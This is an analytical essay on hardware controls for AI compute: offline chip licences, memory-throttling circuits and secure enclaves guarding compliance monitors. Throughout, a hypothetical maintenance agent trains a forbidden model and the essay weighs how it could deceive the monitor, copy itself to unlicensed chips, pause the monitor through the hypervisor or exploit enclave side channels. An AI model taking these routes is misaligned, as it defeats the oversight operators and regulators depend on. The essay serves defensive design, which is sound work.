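A licensed chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken cable, so any grace period for outages also lets it keep computing after a refusal. An operator who wants time for repairs has to renew early, which adds to the computing time in reserve. If chips with 12-hour licences renew when six hours remain, the operator always has at least six hours to fix a fault. But a refusal just after a renewal leaves the six remaining hours plus the new 12, and in those 18 hours the chips can perform 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

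Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Licences that long are a sensible choice against smugglers, who need to keep thousands of chips running for months, but a poor one against an agent that needs ten minutes to copy itself elsewhere. Slowing the chips as soon as a renewal is late, before the allowance runs out, would reduce how much they can compute after a refusal, but honest users would lose speed during every outage.

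A power cut resets each security block's allowance to zero, so after a blackout a data centre would need new licences for all its chips at once, possibly while its network was also down. The firmware design also loses the rest of the current licence, but it can keep unused licences in memory and restart without outside help. However, an owner could stockpile those licences and go on computing after the regulator refused to issue more. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after the chip has sent a signed report that it has used the old ones.

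### An AI on a licensed chip

Both designs are meant to stop people who hold chips they should not have or who use chips without approval. The 2024 design concerns owners, thieves and smugglers. In the 2025 paper, the main adversary is a covert private project that has about a billion dollars and expert knowledge of hardware, and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A state that openly tries to unlock its chips is the harder case. Petrie gives loss of control over AI as one reason for wanting an off-switch, but does not list an AI running on a lawfully owned chip among the adversaries.

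The signature check protects against such an AI as well as it does against a thief. However capable the AI is, it cannot sign a licence unless it obtains the private key or breaks the cryptography. In the main block design, the chip stores only the public key, so the AI cannot find the private key there. The rule that the chip stops if it receives no valid licence works just as well against the AI. The security blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so the maintenance agent could even be the program that forwards the nonces. If it tampered with them, it would receive no valid licence.

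The halt is less certain, because an AI might not have to alter the chip as a smuggler does. It chooses its own programs and might find computations that the meter does not count. For the embedded design, Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks, which applies Anderson's "always invoked" requirement to circuits. In the firmware design, how hard it is to avoid the usage check or disable the halt depends on details that Petrie leaves to the manufacturer.

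Having many blocks helps least against an AI with only software access, because it would look for a logical flaw that all copies of a design share. Mixing designs matters more against such an AI than adding copies. The number of blocks becomes important again if the AI has human helpers with laboratory tools.

Neither design checks what the chip is computing, which is a more basic gap. A licence only permits a particular chip to run. In the running example, the company owns or rents its accelerators lawfully and keeps them where they should be. An authoriser who checked only those facts would keep signing while the agent trained its forbidden model. To stop this, the authoriser has to receive the compliance monitor's verdict before the next renewal and act on it. Petrie mentions licences restricted to particular models or approved workloads, but as future work.

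An AI that wants to keep computing may therefore gain more by deceiving the monitor or the authoriser than by attacking the chip. It has a strong motive, because its chips stop completely if a licence is refused. Licences also control only the chips they are issued for, so if the AI copies itself to accelerators that run without a licence before its allowance runs out, switching off the original chips does not stop the copy.

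### What exists in December 2026

Offline licensing is still a proposal. In 2024 Petrie thought that chipmakers could have the firmware version in use within a year, but Ansari's 2026 survey still lists on-chip off-switches as being in research and development. The embedded version would take longer because leading chip designers would have to do much of the work, and their new accelerators would then take years to replace the old ones. Petrie also warns that faulty blocks could lock out legitimate users, and that secure data centres may object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces because the channel could leak data.

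Companies and lawmakers have put more effort into finding chips than into stopping them. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps show where the chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

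The US Chip Security Act also deals with location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the Act's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. Congress had not passed it by 4 December, when Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the Act will probably become law, but the final text was not yet public.

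Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Regular inspections and signed declarations by a trusted company can qualify, so the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also exempts chips in the United States, so it would not cover the 64 accelerators if they were in an American data centre.

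Another difference is that a licensed chip stops when its permission runs out, whereas the June text provides for no automatic stop when a location check fails. The text allows the department to require a report of the failure, including evidence of tampering, after reasonable time for repairs. The committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), made such reports compulsory.

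Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of whom was interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), assessed five kinds of location check. They found only two that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspection and a ping-based check, which estimates a chip's position from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. The US chip industry's trade association called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

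Secure pings and firmware licensing both need a chip that can prove its identity, and both need firmware that the chip's owner cannot easily replace. The Act could therefore lead chipmakers to build part of what a licensing scheme would use. They would still have to add the allowance and the halt, and a government would have to decide who signs the licences.

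## Slowing a chip while it runs

An expired licence stops all work on a chip, including legitimate work. Ma and Forzani, with their Princeton colleagues Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, propose slowing the chip by degrees instead. Their circuits restrict the memory that supplies data to a GPU's arithmetic units, because a language model uses so much data that a shortage quickly slows it. The effect of a given shortage depends on which of two phases the model is in.

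### Prefill and decode

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, it processes all its input tokens together and produces the first token of its answer. In the decode phase, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode differ in how much computation they do with each number they load from memory. A large model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, do not fit in the chip's fast internal memory, so the chip has to load them repeatedly. With a 4,096-token input, prefill can load a weight once and use it for all 4,096 tokens, while decode for a single user loads the same weight to produce just one token. A weight typically occupies two bytes, and using it for one token takes one multiplication and one addition. Decode therefore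 performs about one operation per byte loaded, and prefill up to about 4,096.

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* that Nvidia's H200 can perform about 206 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. The arithmetic units are therefore the bottleneck in prefill, but in decode they spend most of their time waiting for data. Even when a server answers 128 users together, it can use each weight only 128 times per load in decode, which is still below 206. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports the same division between prefill and decode.

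### Four controls in the memory system

Data reaches a GPU's cores through several kinds of memory. The main memory is large but slower than the others. The L2 cache is smaller and faster, serves all the cores, and keeps copies of data they have recently used. Each core also has a small "shared memory", which the programs running on that core share. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache and one acts on the shared memory.

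The cache-size control limits how much new data the cache can hold. Each piece of data can go into one of 16 slots, called ways, and the control closes some of them to new data. At one eighth of the normal size, two ways remain open. Prefill reuses the same data many times, but a small cache discards it too early, so the chip has to fetch it again from main memory. Prefill performance falls by 80%, which means the same work takes five times as long. Decode reuses little from the cache and loses only 3%. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) found a similar pattern for a smaller store closer to the arithmetic units, whose size strongly affected prefill and hardly affected decode.

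The cache-delay control holds each request to the cache for a set number of clock cycles. When the cache takes eight times as long to respond, decode loses 80% of its performance and prefill loses 3%. Decode loses more because a core waiting for data has very little other arithmetic to do, while during prefill it usually has enough to keep working.

The response-rate control limits how often each section of the cache can send data back. At one eighth of the normal rate, prefill loses 66% of its speed and decode loses 19%.

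The fourth control restricts access to the shared memory in each core. This memory has 32 banks, each of which can normally serve one request per cycle, and the control lets only some of them respond at the same time. With four banks responding, prefill slows by 63% and decode by 17%. Malek (2026) had already designed this control in an undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, at register-transfer level, the description from which engineers generate a chip's circuits. The control can slow some cores without slowing others, whereas the cache controls affect every core on the chip.

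| Control, at one eighth of the resource | Prefill performance lost | Decode performance lost | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
| Cache delay (eight times the normal delay) | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No clear figure |
| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles (3.5–5 microseconds) |
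| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles (3.5 microseconds) |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. Ma and Forzani say that controlling cache size takes 5,120 flip-flops per throttling level, but their formula multiplies 16 ways by 40 cache banks and eight levels, so 5,120 is the total for all eight levels. Their figure for cache delay assumes that each bank holds back only one request at a time, and a circuit that delayed several at once would need more flip-flops. Even so, at roughly 30 transistors per flip-flop, all four controls together need fewer than 800,000 transistors for storage, about as many as 20 of the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's off-switch. The controls need so little circuitry because they resemble circuits that chip designers already use. Intel processors, for example, have a similar way of reserving parts of a cache for important programs.

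Each control changes its setting in a single cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. Cache size is the slowest, at 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed ways stays usable until the chip replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz. The correct figure is about 57 microseconds, so the control settles nearly 900 times faster than they state. Cache delay has no clear settling time because they measured progress in instructions per cycle, which stays fairly steady during decode. Most of the lost time appears as a long tail at the end of the calculation.

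These differences hardly matter for a compliance throttle, because checking the trigger's signature probably takes longer than the switching, and detecting the violation may take longer still.

### Why not lower the clock speed?

Operators can already slow a GPU by capping its power or lowering the clock speed of its cores. Ma and colleagues measured both methods on an H200 and found that they have little effect on ordinary decode. Power caps between 280 and 700 watts changed decode speed by less than 3%, because a GPU that is waiting for data rarely draws enough power to reach the cap. Lowering the core clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz usually slowed decode by about 1% or less when answers were around 1,000 tokens long. A 280-watt cap did cut speed by up to 44% when the GPU produced long answers for many users at once. But decode takes up most of the time in running a language model, so a throttle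 that often fails to slow it is not much use.

Other clocks on the chip have more effect. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, slowing the network that connects the cores to the cache to one eighth of its normal speed cut prefill performance by 87% and decode by 59%. They left clock speeds out of their design because lowering them also slows unrelated work. They also rejected a different way of shrinking the cache, because it changed where data was stored and performance did not fall steadily as the cache shrank.

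### Evidence from the simulator

Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani tested them in AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble Nvidia's A100 from 2020. They ran kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, with sizes taken from three open models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The losses in the table come from two matrix multiplications, one typical of prefill and one typical of decode. To check that these were representative, they measured the models' matrix multiplications on a real A100 and found that those from prefill and decode fell into two distinct groups based on how they used the chip.

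They also added up the simulated times of the five main operations in each model and found the same trends. This total estimates a complete run, but it leaves out minor operations and the time between kernels, and it approximates DeepSeek-V3's attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

Attention is also the main uncertainty about the cache-delay control. During decode, it is far less sensitive to the delay than matrix multiplication, but it took little of the time in these tests, which used texts of at most 4,096 tokens. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* cites earlier work showing that attention becomes the main bottleneck in both phases from about 16,000 tokens. An agent that keeps a long record of its work in its context might therefore lose less than 80% of its decode speed.

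Real servers often process prefill and decode requests together. Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens in a multiplication from 128 to 4,096. Cache delay was effective at low token counts and the other three controls at high counts, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A throttle that has to work on any mixture of requests therefore needs at least two controls.

Combining controls does not simply multiply their effects. If two controls each halve the speed and act independently, a quarter of it should remain. Most pairs left more than that, because the chip was already waiting at one bottleneck and the other added little. In prefill, however, a smaller cache combined with slower main memory left less than a quarter, since the smaller cache sends more requests to main memory. (The paper's formula for this interaction gives such pairs a negative score, while its text calls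 them positive. The explanation in terms of memory traffic supports the text.)

All these tests concern inference, whereas the agent in the running example has started to train a model. Training, like prefill, processes many tokens together, so the three prefill controls would probably slow it, but Ma and Forzani did not test this. They also did not simulate 64 accelerators exchanging data over a network.

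The controls were also tested on other kinds of work, using six programs from Nvidia's standard samples that cover scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. They slowed these programs far less than the language-model kernels. The exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that uses shared memory heavily and slowed down more when the control restricted access to it. Switching off some of the GPU's cores, by contrast, slowed almost every program.

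The test covered only six sample programs at their default settings, and none of them was another kind of neural network. The cache controls also distinguish programs only by how they use memory, so if two customers ran language models on the same chip and one broke the rules, the controls would slow both.

### From a slower phase to a slower job

Suppose prefill takes a share *a* of a job's time and decode takes a share *b*. If the throttle makes prefill take *x* times as long and decode *y* times as long, the whole job takes *ax* + *by* times as long. For example, if a job spends half its time in each phase, and cache delay slows decode fivefold but leaves prefill unchanged, the job takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 times as long.

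The maintenance agent may read long files and write short commands. If it spends 80% of its time in prefill, the same fivefold slowing of decode makes its work take only 1.8 times as long. Adding the cache-size control would bring the overall slowdown close to fivefold, if the two controls did not interfere with each other.

Data centres commonly use separate machines for the two phases, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer that runs very large models. A single request would still take three times as long in the half-and-half case. But if both groups of machines had been fully busy before the slowdown, they would complete only a fifth as many requests per hour, because the decode machines could not keep up.

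Idle time can weaken a throttle's effect. When Ma and colleagues in Erlangen ran small models with short answers, the H200 executed kernels less than half the time and spent the rest waiting for the next kernel to start. If kernels took up exactly half the time and became five times slower, the job would take only two and a half to three times as long, depending on how much of the waiting overlapped with the longer kernels. The Erlangen tests used a mode that leaves such gaps, and a well-tuned server would have fewer. Ma and Forzani's estimates don't include any gaps, so they are probably closer to the most that a throttle can achieve.

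### Resistance to circumvention

Ma and Forzani conclude that software cannot circumvent the controls, but they assume, without testing, that no software can reach the controls and that nobody can alter the chip. A performance simulator cannot test the first assumption because it does not model the finished chip's wiring and firmware, which determine whether software can reach a control. The second assumption is reasonable if the attacker is an AI with only software access. If the attacker is a state, it leaves out the laboratory attacks that Petrie tries to defend against with thousands of security blocks.

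An AI might also rewrite its software to run faster on the throttled chip, without touching the controls. Ma and Forzani argue that this would recover little speed. The kernels in their tests already divide the work to suit the hardware and balance it across the cores, and after a cut the restricted resource becomes the main bottleneck however the software is written. This is plausible because they started from highly optimised programs, but they did not measure how much speed further tuning could recover after a cut. They add that an AI could switch to a simpler model, which they count as a success because the throttle has made the AI less capable. Whether a simpler model is also safer depends on what the AI is trying to do.

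Ma and Forzani leave detection and triggering to others but mention two possibilities. A detector on the chip could judge the model's behaviour, which would require a better understanding of what happens inside AI models, or an outside authority could send a signed order. Either way, the path that carries the trigger needs the same protection as the throttle, so the assumption that no software can interfere has to hold for that path as well as for the circuits they designed.

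The chip runs at full speed until a trigger arrives, so the controls alone do not fail closed. Adding a licence could make them do so. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, the 64 rented accelerators would together do less work than one normal chip, whereas an 80% cut would leave them doing the work of about 13.

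### Slowing or stopping on an uncertain verdict

Computer security researchers have already faced the choice between slowing a program and stopping it. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argued that false alarms will never disappear, because legitimate use keeps changing and the same action can be proper for an administrator and a violation for an intruder. Their system, pH, monitored each program's requests to the operating system and delayed them when they were unusual for that program. The delay doubled with every unusual request among the last 128, so ten of them made it 1,024 times as long. A single false alarm caused a barely noticeable delay, but a long series of unusual requests caused time-outs that in effect ended the program.

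In tests against three attacks, pH's delays alone seriously hindered the intruder. To stop all three attacks, pH also had to block suspicious programs from launching other programs.

Ma and Forzani make a similar case for AI. They think a full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, while gradual slowing suits an AI whose intentions nobody can determine. With several throttling levels, an operator could slow the chip further as the monitor's confidence rose. The AI also has less to gain by interfering with a mild slowdown than with a complete stop.

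But uncertainty alone does not make slowing the best response. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the maintenance agent is training a forbidden model, and an official needs an hour to investigate. Stopping a legitimate job for that hour loses work worth 100, and slowing it to a fifth of full speed loses work worth 80. Suppose also that the harm from forbidden training is proportional to its speed, and that an hour at full speed does harm equal to 300 in the same units. Slowing then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, compared with 0.7 × 100 = 70 for stopping.

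| Response during the hour | Harm of 200 at full speed | Harm of 300 at full speed | Harm of 300, and a stop costs an honest user 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| A fifth of full speed | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| Stop | 70 | 70 | 84 |

As long as both losses are proportional to speed, slowing is never the best choice, however uncertain the verdict. The operator should leave the agent alone if the expected harm is low and stop it if the expected harm is high. Slowing becomes the best choice in the last column because stopping causes an extra loss. For example, an honest user might lose unsaved work, or other programs on the same chip might have to stop too.

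Slowing can also be better if harm rises more than proportionally with speed. An agent at a fifth of its normal speed might work slowly enough for a person to check every action, which could remove most of the danger. The monitor can also keep collecting new readings as evidence, which it could not do if the job were stopped.

If the official needs two hours instead of one, an agent running at a fifth of full speed does 24 minutes of full-speed work. That may be acceptable for a training run that needs weeks, but not for an agent that needs only a few more commands to copy itself elsewhere.

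## Secure enclaves and whom they protect against

A compliance monitor is a program, so it needs protection from anyone who controls the operating system or hypervisor beneath it. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are meant to provide that protection, and cloud providers already rent out machines with them. But chipmakers designed enclaves to protect a customer's workload from whoever operates the machine, whereas a throttle has to protect a monitor from the workload.

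### How an enclave works

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors prevent this. A small separate processor on the same chip starts before the main cores and generates a random key for each protected virtual machine. It loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that passes data between the processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. No software can read the key, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The data stays unencrypted inside the processor, because encrypting it there too would be unacceptably slow.

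Encryption alone would not protect a monitor. The hypervisor still decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses, so it could replace the monitor's data with an old copy even though it can't read either version. AMD's processors therefore keep a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4,096 bytes of memory, which takes up about 0.4% of the total. Each entry records which virtual machine owns that piece of memory and the address where it should appear, and the processor checks the entry when the virtual machine uses its private memory. The hypervisor can still reassign memory, but the hardware then marks the new piece as unaccepted, and only the virtual machine can accept it.

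AMD (2020) states in its white paper on SEV-SNP that a virtual machine reading its private memory must get either the value it last wrote or an error. If the monitor shuts down on any such error, an attacker can crash it but cannot edit its rules undetected.

Intel's TDX gives similar protection. A module between the host and the virtual machines keeps them apart, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains. The hardware also marks each small block of memory as protected or unprotected (Intel, 2026). Outside software that tries to read a protected block gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. Some configurations add a short check value to each block to detect changes to its contents.

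### Programs, virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates selected parts of a single program's code and data and leaves the operating system outside the enclave. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that early enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, whereas a confidential virtual machine can run ordinary applications.

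Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely, and a short program in an SGX enclave could come close. A confidential virtual machine is more convenient, but it adds the operating system to the trusted computing base, and a flaw in the operating system can expose the monitor even if the hardware works perfectly.

The processor's protection does not cover a GPU's own cores and memory. Nvidia extends the protection to them with a confidential computing mode, first offered on the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that this mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU and software in that virtual machine agree on secret keys to protect the data they exchange. A firewall in the GPU keeps the host (the machine's own operating system and hypervisor) out of a protected region of the GPU's memory.

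| Technology | What it isolates | What a monitor inside would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Intel's hardware and firmware, and the monitor's own code |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The chipmaker's hardware and firmware, the monitor's code and its operating system |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Work on a GPU and its exchanges with a confidential virtual machine | All of the above for the virtual machine, plus Nvidia's hardware, firmware and driver |

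The last row matters if the monitor is itself a large neural network that needs a GPU. The monitor's trusted computing base then includes a system that outsiders can hardly inspect. Gu and colleagues had to piece that system's design together from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software and their own experiments.

The H100's protection also has gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the chip does not encrypt its own main memory or its direct links to other H100s, and that the next generation encrypts both. Ansari's survey from April 2026 still described confidential computing across several GPUs as a future feature. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had reported training and inference results on eight B200 GPUs in one confidential machine. The agent's 64 accelerators would fill eight such machines, but the benchmark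 did not measure traffic between machines, which the paper describes as structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. It also assumed the system was secure.

### Whom the designers had in mind

AMD's white paper lists the chip's hardware, its security processor and the virtual machine itself as fully trusted. It treats everything else, including the hypervisor, the device drivers and other virtual machines, as malicious and possibly working together. These assumptions suit a hospital that rents a server for patient records, because it wants to keep the cloud company's staff from reading them and has no reason to attack its own virtual machine.

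A throttle must guard against the workload itself, which is the AI it governs. If an operator puts that AI in a confidential virtual machine, the hardware protects the AI just as it would protect a hospital's records. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware of which software it loaded, doesn't change this because, as Asad and colleagues point out, it identifies the software without showing that the software behaves well. An enclave can still help a throttle, but how much depends on what the operator puts inside it.

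### Three ways to place the monitor and the AI

Suppose the monitor runs in a confidential virtual machine and the maintenance agent runs in an ordinary one on the same server. This setup fits the chipmakers' assumptions well, because Intel and AMD already treat other virtual machines and the hypervisor as hostile. An agent that broke into the hypervisor would be in the position of the malicious operator they had in mind. If the enclave held, the agent could not read the monitor's signing key or change its rules.

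The agent could still try to control the data the monitor receives. Data normally enters a confidential virtual machine through shared, unencrypted memory, and the enclave has no general way to verify a device's report, so the accelerators would have to sign their readings. Alternatively, newer AMD processors let a device prove its identity and then exchange data directly with the virtual machine's private memory. But a GPU connected in this way belongs to the monitor's virtual machine, so the monitor would presumably have to pass on the agent's jobs itself. That would help to meet Anderson's condition that no path bypasses the check, but it would make the monitor larger and busier.

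An operator could instead put the monitor and the AI in the same confidential virtual machine. By default, this protects both from the host but not from each other. AMD's SEV-SNP can add a barrier between them by dividing the virtual machine into four privilege levels, with 0 the highest. Each page of memory has separate permissions for each level, and code can grant permissions only to less privileged levels. Asad and colleagues cite running a security monitor as one reason for having these levels.

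The monitor could run at level 0 and the agent's operating system at level 2. The monitor could then read the agent's memory, but the agent could not access the monitor's, even if it took over its operating system. The monitor would see much more than it could from a separate virtual machine. However, some deployments run the whole operating system at level 0, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it has the same privileges as the security code.

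The privilege levels also do not determine who controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues observe that the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU attached to it. If the GPU's driver runs in the agent's operating system, an agent that controls that system can probably run any work on the GPU. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the driver's commands or issue them itself.

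A hypervisor can also start a second virtual machine that contains the AI without the monitor. Gloria Z regards this as a large gap in plans to govern AI with enclaves, because the report from one virtual machine doesn't cover the others. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part can perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in less than four months. Closing the gap requires accelerators that run only with the monitor's permission, which is a form of licence.

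The remaining arrangement puts the AI in the enclave and leaves the monitor outside. A company might want this to keep a cloud provider from copying its model. But the enclave also stops a monitor on the provider's side from reading the AI's memory or registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on.

Gu and colleagues measured how much of an H100's control information is hidden from the host in confidential mode. They read about 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a host normally controls the GPU. About 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error code in ordinary mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode. Newer AMD processors can also hide performance counters and even the encrypted contents of memory from the hypervisor. Security engineers want to remove these signals because they leak information about customers, but a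 compliance monitor might need some of them as evidence.

The monitor can still observe network traffic, power use and when the virtual machine calls the hypervisor, and it can still stop the AI. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can regain control or end a virtual machine at any time, without that machine's cooperation. Intel likewise does not let protected virtual machines deny service to the hypervisor. The threat model in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, by Aktas, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2023), included a malicious virtual machine and denial of service against the host. An AI in an enclave can therefore hide much of its work, but it should not be able to keep the machine running against the operator's will.

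If a throttle depends on knowing what the AI is doing, it is better to give the monitor a separate enclave or a higher privilege level within a shared one. Leaving the monitor outside is adequate for simpler rules, such as a cap on total computing, if the accelerators report their use accurately.

### Enclaves do not guarantee running time

A hypervisor that can stop a virtual machine can also stop a monitor in an enclave. AMD's threat model doesn't guarantee a protected virtual machine any minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor can always keep it from running. Intel's security objectives exclude availability for the same reason, according to Google's review of TDX 1.5. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares four technologies, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and lists denial of service against the virtual machine as out of scope for all of them. Nvidia's GPU protection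 has the same limit.

An agent that had taken over the hypervisor could pause the monitor in the enclave, even though it could not forge a verdict. The throttle therefore has to fail closed, meaning that each accelerator runs only while the enclave keeps sending it fresh, signed permissions. If the agent paused the monitor, the accelerators it runs on would then stop too.

The monitor should sign a new permission only if it has complete readings for the whole interval since the last one. A hypervisor can pause and resume the monitor's virtual machine at will, so a monitor that is running when it signs may still have missed most of what happened in that interval. The monitor also needs a reliable clock, which AMD's recent processors can provide in a form that the hypervisor cannot alter.

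A monitor at privilege level 0 has the same problem, because the hypervisor controls when each level runs. In AMD's design, the operating system sets a flag when it requests a service from level 0, and the service clears the flag when it finishes. An uncompromised operating system can therefore detect that the service never ran. An agent that controls the operating system may not want the monitor to run, so the accelerator has to do the check itself and stop if no permission arrives.

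Asad and colleagues suggest redundancy for workloads that must stay available. A second monitor on another server would keep one broken machine from halting all 64 accelerators, but it would also give attackers a second place to look for a signing key.

### Weaknesses open to ordinary programs

Researchers have found many weaknesses in enclaves. These differ greatly in the access an attacker needs, and also in what they reveal. Many leak data without allowing the attacker to change anything, so the damage to a throttle depends on what leaks. The agent would learn little from readings of its own activity, but the monitor's exact thresholds would show it how far it could go before the monitor reacted. A leaked signing key would do the most damage, since anyone who had it could issue permissions for the accelerators.

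An attacker can exploit some weaknesses just by running a program on the same processor as the enclave. Programs on the same processor share caches and other circuits, which can become side channels that leak information through timing or other traces of activity. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which could make protected memory readable to other software on the same machine. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that vendors have patched the known Spectre-type flaws, but that nobody can rule out undiscovered ones.

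These weaknesses are the most relevant to an AI with software access only. The maintenance agent already has permission to write and run programs, so it would not need an administrator's password or a human helper to exploit them. Patches help, but the vendors do not promise complete protection, and AMD places side channels of this kind outside its threat model. Keeping the agent's programs off the processor that runs the monitor is more dependable, which is one argument for giving the monitor dedicated hardware.

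GPUs need the same precaution. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found side channels in GPU caches and faults in the feature that divides one Nvidia GPU among several users. Those attacks typically depend on the attacker and the victim sharing direct access to the GPU, as an agent and a neural-network monitor would if they ran on the same chip.

### Weaknesses that require control of the machine

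Other attacks require control of the hypervisor or the host's operating system. Enclaves are supposed to withstand an attacker with that control, so vendors usually respond with a fix or with advice to customers.

On older AMD processors, a hypervisor could infer some of a virtual machine's data from patterns in its encrypted memory. AMD responded with a feature that hides the encrypted data from the hypervisor. The feature protects a monitor only if the operator has turned it on, but a virtual machine can refuse to start without it.

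Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) concerns research suggesting that an attacker with full control of the hypervisor could more easily exploit existing flaws in cryptographic software inside an enclave. Intel accepted that one of the two reported techniques defeated the purpose of an additional protective feature. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a finding that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing shared hardware. Intel pointed to its existing guidance for writing software that resists such leaks, so a monitor's developers would have to follow that guidance themselves, especially in the code that uses the signing key.

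Gu and colleagues found that some of the bookkeeping data exchanged between a confidential virtual machine and an H100 was unprotected, which could let a hostile host partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's work. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting that data too.

AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, are a more serious case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from these chips. According to Asad and colleagues, an attacker with this secret can forge attestation reports. A regulator might then accept a report from a monitor that was not running in an enclave.

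An AI with only software access must gain control of the host before it can use weaknesses of this kind, and that usually means finding another flaw first. On rented accelerators, the agent has no legitimate access to the hypervisor. But a company that owns its servers might well give a maintenance agent administrator rights over them. That agent would start with the access these attacks require, and the monitor's safety would depend on the enclave alone.

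### The voltage finding

The Plundervolt attack bears directly on throttle design. Researchers used a software interface for tuning a processor's voltage and frequency to cause computing errors that leaked keys from an enclave. Gloria Z includes Plundervolt among the flaws that vendors could patch. Ansari lists it with several others as evidence that SGX has been hard to secure in practice.

Clock limits and power caps, the usual ways to slow a chip, are closely related to voltage. If the throttle and the monitor are on the same processor, an interface that gives software too much freedom over these settings could endanger the monitor. The throttle should therefore accept only a few fixed levels that the manufacturer has tested for correct operation, and only from the monitor.

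Ma and Forzani's design looks safer in this respect, because it leaves voltage and clock speed alone.

### Weaknesses that require physical access

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves by observing traffic to its DDR5 memory, the type that recent servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places the attack outside the threat model and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

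The finding also applies to GPUs, because Nvidia's protection relies on a confidential virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers saying their attack also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation.

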